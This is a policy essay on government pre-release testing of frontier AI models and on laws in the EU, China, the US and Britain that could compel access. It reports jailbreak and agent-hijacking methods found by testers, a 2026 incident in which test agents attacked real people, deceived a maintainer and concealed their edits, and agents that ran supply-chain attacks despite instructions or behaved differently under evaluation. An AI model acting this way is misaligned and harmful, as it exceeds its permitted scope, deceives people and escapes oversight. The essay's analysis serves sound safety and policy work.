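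Even an alarming result can work as advertising. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported one of AISI's tests much like a contest between two products. AISI's results on the Zero Energy network included a price comparison. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than double the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that wants a model to look for security holes in its own network might see those figures as a reason to choose GPT-6.2 Astra.

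Companies say less about two other likely motives. One is government business. AISI notes that the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also cover the use of AI in public services, so a company that refused to work with AISI could damage its wider relationship with the government.

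Developers also cooperate to head off stricter laws. Politicians have less reason to make testing compulsory if the voluntary system seems to work. Developers may want to avoid sudden orders too, like the one in June 2026 that made Anthropic switch off two products.

### What cooperation costs them

Testing risks delaying a launch and takes a good deal of staff time. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI built special versions of its systems and met the testers about once a week from May to August. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact with government testers during critical phases.

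Every outside body with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. In early May 2026, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR, a private group. They seemed to want money, and METR (2026) thinks they may have been after access to frontier models. A government institute would be at least as attractive a target.

Cooperating can also bring bad publicity that a developer would have avoided by refusing the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest of 12 runs in its headline, and explains only further down that the model lacked the safeguards that customers get.

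### Flaws found and fixed

The best public evidence of how many flaws CAISI found, and how many of them developers fixed, comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 does not show either number.

According to OpenAI, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, helped CAISI understand its design. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of the agent.

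The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The result is impressive, but CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the product went on sale, so it mostly supports continued testing after release.

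AISI's work with OpenAI started earlier, in May 2025. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed what they found and let them try again. The testing continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which identified settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any checks. OpenAI fixed the product in some cases, and in others it changed how it enforced its rules or trained its filters further.

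According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. AISI could continue testing because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

Both institutes tested the filters on Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Some early filters let harmful requests through if the text falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or broke dangerous phrases into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the whole structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

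These accounts are credible about the flaws, since companies rarely invent weaknesses in their own products. They are less informative about how much safer the products became, because neither company gives the success rate of attacks before and after the repairs. Both also had good reason to describe the flaws they had fixed and omit any that remained.

Later tests suggest that the repairs made attacks harder but did not stop them. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. That spring, its experts took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI produced a patch, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking whether it worked.

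### AISI's July 2026 incident

Testing can itself do harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models with their cyber filters off. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

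In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had set up. The ten runs were therefore not independent, so the rates for the two models are only rough.

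GPT-5.6 Sol did less. CyberScoop reports that the model reused login tokens left by another agent to try to recover accounts. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though OpenAI says this set-up did not work.

AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, partly because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened it in an isolated environment. AISI accepts some of the blame because it had allowed internet access when models were weaker, did not reconsider quickly enough, and had nobody watching the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions.

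Some observers thought the danger was obvious, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That criticism seems fair, but AISI was more open afterwards than the companies had been about their own incidents, and it released some of the prompts it had used.

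A developer could reasonably cite the incident as a drawback of sharing models, because headlines named Anthropic's product even though customers could not buy the version AISI tested. But the companies' own testing record was no better. The Hugging Face attack began in an OpenAI test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. Testing powerful agents with weak containment is dangerous regardless of who runs the test.

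Both companies responded by reviewing their terms for outside testers. OpenAI said it would look at requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic announced new rules for third-party testers on 31 August. Such rules make sense, but restricting internet access can make a test less realistic, because a human attacker would have it.

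AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber test instead of granting it by default. It also promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work still to do.

Anthropic kept cooperating after the incident and worked closely with AISI on the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked in every run they sampled. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

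Five of the six other models in the experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. They included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had kept from AISI before launch, so AISI did get the model by November at the latest.

### Supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the real victims will later install. After July, AISI wanted to know whether other models would try this without being asked, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. This time the whole test ran in a simulation, again with the cyber filters off.

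Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task and completed the attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

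AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

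OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a more favourable result. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, the new model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true because OpenAI described an overall tendency, while AISI examined one kind of failure that had already happened in the real world. A company that relied on its own average could miss that a model had improved overall but become worse in one dangerous situation.

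GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently once it noticed signs of a simulation, so AISI's percentages are better for comparing models than for forecasting what the model would do on the open internet. Even the comparison is uncertain if one model is better than another at spotting simulations.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, but AISI did not publish its findings until 28 September. Between those dates, OpenAI updated the card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

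### Has a government test ever stopped a release?

None of the well-documented government tests is known to have delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks, and launched GPT-6 Astra after AISI had tested it. The closest case is the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the US government requested, but it is unclear whether a test result prompted the request. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models came after their release and followed a report by Amazon researchers.

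The tests may still have influence. OpenAI and AISI worked together for months across two launches in 2025, which gave OpenAI time to fix flaws without delaying either launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings inform day-to-day contact with companies and strengthen real safeguards. A company that delayed a launch by a week to fix a flaw would also have little reason to announce it.

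It is also possible that testers have not yet found a danger serious enough to justify stopping a release. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because the developer decides how much risk is too much and does not have to publish the testers' advice.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences if the explanation is not good enough. Voluntary testing partly meets the first condition. Developers also discuss the findings with testers, though nobody can make them do so. The third condition is not met, because AISI and CAISI cannot impose consequences.

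### What selective submission does to the record

Pre-release tests cover only the models that developers chose to submit. If developers are less willing to submit dangerous models, the results will make models overall look safer than they are, even if every test is accurate.

Suppose developers build 100 models and 20 of them are dangerous. They submit 95% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones.

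| | Safe | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 76 | 10 | 12% |
| Withheld | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| All models | 80 | 20 | 20% |

Even testers who made no mistakes would find that 12% of the models they saw were dangerous, when the true figure for all models is 20%. Longer testing windows and deeper access would not correct this, because the error comes from which models reach the testers.

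There is little sign so far that developers withhold models because the models are dangerous. AISI got Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and all three were exceptionally good at hacking. The one model that Anthropic is known to have withheld in 2026, Mythos 5.1, behaved better than an earlier Mythos model in Anthropic's own simulations. But outsiders know of only a handful of cases, and they would probably not hear about a dangerous model that a developer kept entirely to itself.

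Selection can also happen after a model has reached the testers. A developer might offer a version that performs well, or agree to cyber tests and decline biological ones. Publication is selective too, as the public has seen only some of CAISI's evaluations, and outsiders don't know whether those are typical.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because testers can download them without the developer's cooperation. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

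### Why silence can count against a developer

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers in 1981 that offer a reply to the worry about selection. They analysed sellers who can prove how good their products are. Buyers expect a seller with a good product to prove it, so they treat silence as a bad sign, which pushes sellers to disclose.

In the example above, 71% of the withheld models are dangerous. Once customers and governments realise this, the developers of the four safe models among them have a strong reason to submit them. Once they do, every model still withheld is dangerous and everyone knows it, so the other developers no longer gain anything by withholding theirs.

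The same thing happens when danger is a matter of degree. Suppose models have danger scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a test reveals the exact score. If nobody submits a model, observers assume that each one scores 50, the average. Any developer whose model scores below 50 then does better by submitting it. The remaining models score between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so developers whose models score below 75 submit them as well. The average of the rest rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only the most dangerous model is left.

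If this worked for AI, governments might not need a legal power to get models. But it works only if submitting a model puts little burden on the developer, the developer cares what observers think, and observers know whether it submitted the model. They often don't know when agreements and results are secret. The test also has to be accurate. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so a dangerous model might still get a good result.

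Withholding a model from testing also has to look suspicious if developers are to feel pressure to cooperate. When Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI, the most likely explanation was pressure from the US government, so observers had little reason to conclude that the model was especially dangerous. Developers can also have other innocent reasons for withholding a model, such as a busy tester, a tight launch date or a worry about leaks.

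Suppose such reasons lead developers to submit only 60% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, they then withhold 32 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones. Only about 24% of the withheld models are dangerous, barely more than the 20% for all models, so a developer loses very little by withholding a model and faces almost no pressure to submit it.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985. In a simple version with danger scores, let *q* be the share of developers who cannot submit for innocent reasons, whatever their model's score. The others submit if their score is below some threshold *t*. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* has to equal the average score that observers expect from a silent developer. Solving for *t* gives

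*t* = 100 / (1 + √*q*)

If no developer has an innocent reason for not submitting, *t* is 100 and everyone submits, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. If 1% have one, *t* falls to about 91, so developers with the most dangerous 9% of scores can stay silent and be mistaken for those with an innocent reason. If 25% have one, *t* is about 67, and a third of the developers who could submit a model choose not to. So when few developers have an innocent reason, many more can stay silent without one, and they are the ones with the most dangerous models.

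Better information would help restore the pressure on developers to cooperate. AISI's letter about Mythos 5.1 helped by suggesting that Anthropic had not singled AISI out. Developers could announce with each release whether a government institute had tested the model, for how long and, if none had, who decided against testing. Observers would still need a way to check a developer's excuse for the lack of testing, which is difficult when the excuse rests on an unpublished government request.

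## Which laws can compel access, and what would compulsion change?

The European Union can fine a developer that refuses to let officials evaluate its model, and China requires a government review before a company opens a chatbot to the public. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a law giving government testers a right to examine unreleased frontier models. Members of Congress have proposed several access laws, though one of the main bills would send private auditors instead of government testers.

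### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including American ones. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The office can do this if the developer's information was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, which lets testers' software send it queries, or by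 other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer can face the same fine for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Article 93 also lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

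These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. They seem to have had little visible use in their first four months. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September through months of talks. This is European officials' best-known success in getting a frontier American model, but it is weak evidence about the new powers because ENISA is a separate agency and its talks began before the powers took effect.

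The powers probably do not reach a model before it goes on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Articles 91 and 92 also refer to the model's "provider", which the Act defines as someone who puts it on the market. On the natural reading, the Commission cannot demand access to a wholly new model that is not yet available in Europe.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer was already selling a related model. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a company builds from one large initial training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after launch. An unreleased checkpoint could therefore count as a later version of a model already on the market. The developer would reply that Article 2(8) protects development work, and only the EU's courts could settle the dispute.

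The Commission should at least know that a new model is coming. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will be reached, which can happen during training. Officials can then start talks, but before launch they depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation, much as AISI does.

A developer can also release a model in America first and in Europe months later, or never. The Act largely excludes models that a company uses only internally. When the Act's powers do apply, they don't settle which version testers get. Article 92 doesn't mention a helpful-only model, so a developer could offer the commercial product and argue that it is "the model concerned".

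### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This requirement covers most public chatbots. The process works much like a licence because the company needs the regulator to accept its filing.

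Companies do a large part of the testing themselves. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and asks the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

Officials test models too. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's local branches were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data. The Measures require companies to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors and provide technical help.

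Chinese officials therefore have a power that AISI and CAISI lack, since a company that refuses the review cannot lawfully launch its chatbot. But most of the testing examines what the model says, and political content is a central concern. A model could pass and still be able to break into a company's network, because a set of questions is a poor test of that ability. The Measures also do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

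### American states, existing federal powers and Britain

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

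An advocate of private verification complains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the three states' laws leave developers "grading their own homework". If that description is right, none of the laws lets a state official run an unreleased model. Audits also differ from government access. An auditor hired by the company may see a great deal, but the state normally gets a report and has to trust the auditor's work.

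President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report large training runs and the results of their own safety tests, but it did not require them to give the government access to their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed that it could cut off foreign access to a model after release, but that power does not give testers access before release.

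Britain has no frontier AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A science minister has said that testing could remain voluntary, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*.

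### The bills in Congress

The proposal closest to an inspection right is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or any substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

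The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government failed to finish its review in time. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer denied that the bill was about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

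U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the NSA deeper access but less power. The bill would require developers to provide a model's weights, and the files and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. With the weights, the NSA could train away the model's refusals itself, so it would depend less on the developer for a helpful-only version. Afterwards, the NSA could only offer guidance, which the developer would be free to ignore.

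Warner's bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The aim is sensible, but the definition is awkward to apply because someone may have to test a model to determine whether the law requires testing it. The bill requires a new board to determine which capabilities count.

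Its penalty may also be too small. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, though a court could impose more. At the minimum, three weeks of fines would total $2.1 million, less than a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in each hour. A developer that breaks the rule would also get seven days' notice, and could avoid enforcement in that time by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

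The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead require the largest developers to hire a private, government-licensed "independent verification organization". The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could ask for records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed, and would report at least every six months. Officials could order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident, and could see the full report and the material behind it, but they would have no general right to run the model themselves. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and has been with two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

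However, the government would gain a strong emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only by the developer's staff. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge either in court. Fines for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

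Officials would have no access of their own, so they would rely heavily on the verifiers for evidence to support an emergency order. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The system would therefore depend on verifiers being willing to report findings that are bad for a client. The bill tries to protect their independence with licensing and conflict-of-interest rules.

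Less is public about the Senate negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, whose draft text had not been released as of mid-September. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The Commerce Secretary could also send government auditors to test products, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Warner told Reuters that he thought much of the draft dealt with reporting incidents after they happened (*'I'm not a doomer'*, The Straits Times).

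Anthropic has also written a bill. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on a Politico report, the bill would create a limited power to stop models that pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators under the Commerce Department, whose salaries the developers might pay, would assess the danger, but only a federal court in Washington could stop the model.

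Anthropic says the bill reflects policies it has advocated since June. The company deserves credit for proposing a binding power over its own products, but it has set a high threshold for using that power. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks in a simulation would probably not have met that threshold without further evidence that a disaster was close.

| Proposal | Who gets access | When | What the government could do next | Position in early December 2026 |
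|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | Make release depend on its recommendations, if it finishes on time | In two House committees |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA, including the weights | At least 21 days before release | Offer voluntary guidance | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Throughout, with reports at least every six months | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In two House committees, with a rewrite under way |
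| Senate negotiators' draft | Government auditors | Unclear | Block a release, subject to court challenge | No published text as of mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators under the Commerce Department | Unclear | Ask a court to stop a model | A company proposal |

Two other House bills sound similar but would do very different things. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. It might therefore not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the government's role in testing agreements a firmer legal basis by writing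 the agreements into law, but would keep them voluntary for developers.

All these bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their supporters can reintroduce them, and the new Congress may be more open to them. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published principles that included a federal testing role (Roll Call: *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

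The President is a bigger obstacle. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

Supporters also disagree about how far federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling this a "generational mistake". Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, now wants to keep any state law that is stricter than the federal one.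 Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

### The case for compulsion

Under a mandatory system, a developer that withheld a model would be breaking the law. A government would no longer have to find out why Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1, or persuade it to share the next model. It could demand access and penalize the developer for not providing it.

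A duty that applied to every developer would also be fairer to those that cooperate. A company that gives testers a month may now fall behind a rival that gives them a week. If both had to allow the same minimum, neither would gain by cutting the test short. Developers that already want long tests therefore have some reason to support a law.

Compulsion would improve the evidence too. A law that covered every frontier model would remove the bias that arises when developers choose which models to submit, at least among models they planned to release. It would also remove most innocent reasons for not submitting a model, so customers and investors could treat a missing test as a bad sign.

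Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want mandatory, independent audits, and tests before both internal and external deployment. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports their point, since Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. A law could let developers protect real trade secrets but give someone else the final decision on what to remove.

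A statute could also protect the testers. CAISI has no statutory basis and little money, and the White House has taken a close interest in its work. Congress could give it a fixed budget and a duty to publish. A later president could still weaken the centre, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

### The case against compulsion

The most practical objection is that testers also need people, computers and time. A June draft of federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its current budget, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. The NSA has more experience of secret work and cyberattacks, but reviewing biological dangers would take it well beyond its usual work. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack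 the necessary capacity and security clearances.

The number of new models makes this harder. The average number under review equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the length of each review in days. Anthropic and OpenAI launched six models in September 2026, counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately. If that pace continued and all the models were covered, about six would be under review at once with 30-day reviews, and about twelve with 60-day reviews. Testers could save work where two products shared the same weights, but substantial modifications and models from other companies would add to the total. If a shortage of staff made the government miss its deadline, the American AI Security Act would give the developer a legal right to release the model.

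There is good reason for that rule, since without it an overloaded or hostile agency could block a product by doing nothing. Its effect depends on when the 30 days begin. If they begin when the NSA first gets access, a developer can use them up by sending documents slowly. American merger law deals with this problem. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the extra waiting period starts only when the companies have supplied it. A testing law could likewise start the 30 days when the developer has delivered the right version and all the required information.

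Secure facilities are a particular concern under Warner's bill because giving the NSA a model's weights creates another copy that a foreign intelligence service might try to steal. Having the weights does free testers from the developer's usage limits. Testing on the developer's servers avoids the extra copy but lets the developer watch the tests, which is reasonable for an ordinary test but a poor choice if officials suspect deception.

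Compulsion could make OpenAI and Anthropic less candid with government testers than they were in 2025, and that loss would be the hardest to repair. A law can require documents and specify model versions, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention a weakness that nobody asked about. If every admission could later support a fine, company lawyers would want to check what engineers told the testers, and might insist on giving only what the law required.

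Developers could also challenge an access law in court. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets in a regulator's files can be property that the Constitution protects. But it also accepted in that case that a government can require a company to disclose data in return for permission to sell its product, if the company knows the rules in advance. A well-drafted access law would probably survive a challenge, but the lawsuit could delay its first use for longer than a model stays in use.

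Governments can also abuse a power to block models. An administration that disliked a company could keep finding problems with its products. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and court review help protect against this, and any law that lets officials stop a release should have similar protections.

Compulsion and cooperation can coexist, though. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators do best when they start with persuasion and keep severe penalties in reserve. American aviation works along these lines. Pilots must obey safety rules, but they can report mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. An AI law could similarly require access to named versions of a model and protect developers that voluntarily disclose a weakness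 before testers find it.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 also suggests that companies can keep cooperating under pressure. After the June order forced it to switch off two products, it promised the US government more access and staff. Such help might be less frank than help a company gives freely, but that worry seems a better argument for a narrow law than for no law. The strongest reason for caution is the lack of capacity, since a government that cannot test the models it already receives would gain little from a right to receive more.

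An access law outside the United States also could not override an American order that forbids a developer to share its model. The EU can fine an American developer, and Britain could pass a law to do the same, but a developer under such an order would have to break one law or the other, and would probably obey its own government.

### One model under three systems

Suppose an American company finishes the main training of a new model on 1 March and lets its staff use it the same day. Engineers keep refining it until mid-April, and this work makes it much better at breaking into networks. The company plans to give it to American partners on 1 May and to sell it everywhere, including Europe, on 1 June.

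**The voluntary system.** Under the June 2026 executive order, the company could offer the government the model from 1 April, 30 days before the partners get it. If it also shares the final version in mid-April, with the safeguards off, testers have about two weeks to discover the new skill. They can warn the company and help its engineers check a repair before May. This is a good outcome, and no court or deadline interferes with it. But the company could also offer only the weaker version from 1 April, wait until 28 April, or decline. It could also release the model on schedule despite an alarming report. If the US government asks the company to complete the American review first, AISI may have only May, or no time at all.

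Under the EU AI Act, the Commission probably knows about the model before 1 March, because the company must notify it. The Commission can ask for a meeting, but it has no clear power to demand access while the model is off the EU market, so the American preview in May does not help it. On 1 June, it can start an investigation into systemic risk, for which the Act sets no fixed timetable. If the AI Office acts at once, gives the company two weeks to provide access and spends four weeks testing, it will have results in mid-July. If it first asks for documents under Article 91 and finds them insufficient, the results could easily slip to August. The Commission can then order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, which is more than AISI or CAISI can do, but by then customers will have had the model for at least six weeks.

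Under the American AI Security Act, a bill from November, the company must submit the model by 2 March to be sure of releasing it on 1 May, because the NSA's review can take 60 days. On 2 March, the model does not yet have its most dangerous skill. When the company finishes refining it in mid-April, the NSA has to decide whether the changes are a substantial modification that needs a new review. If it decides they are, the launch may slip to June. If it decides they are not, or nobody tells it about them, it approves a version that customers will never get. If the NSA misses the deadline because it lacks staff, the company can release the model without a completed review.

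| | Voluntary system | EU rules | November bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest access that the company cannot lawfully refuse | None | 1 June | Before the first release |
| Can officials make the company fix or withhold the model? | No | Yes, but only once it is on the market | Yes, if the NSA finishes in time |
| Does anyone have to test it while only staff use it? | No | No | Apparently not |
| Most likely failure | The company offers a weak version or too little time | Results arrive after people are using the model | The NSA reviews an early version or misses its deadline |

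None of the three clearly requires an outside test between 1 March and 30 April, while only the company's own staff are using the model. A law could fill that gap by requiring access when a developer first makes a frontier model widely available to its employees, and then a shorter check of the final version. Testers would have two months with a model close to the finished one, and if it changed late, no one would have to choose between delaying the launch and approving a version other than the one released.

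## What could an international body do without inspection rights?

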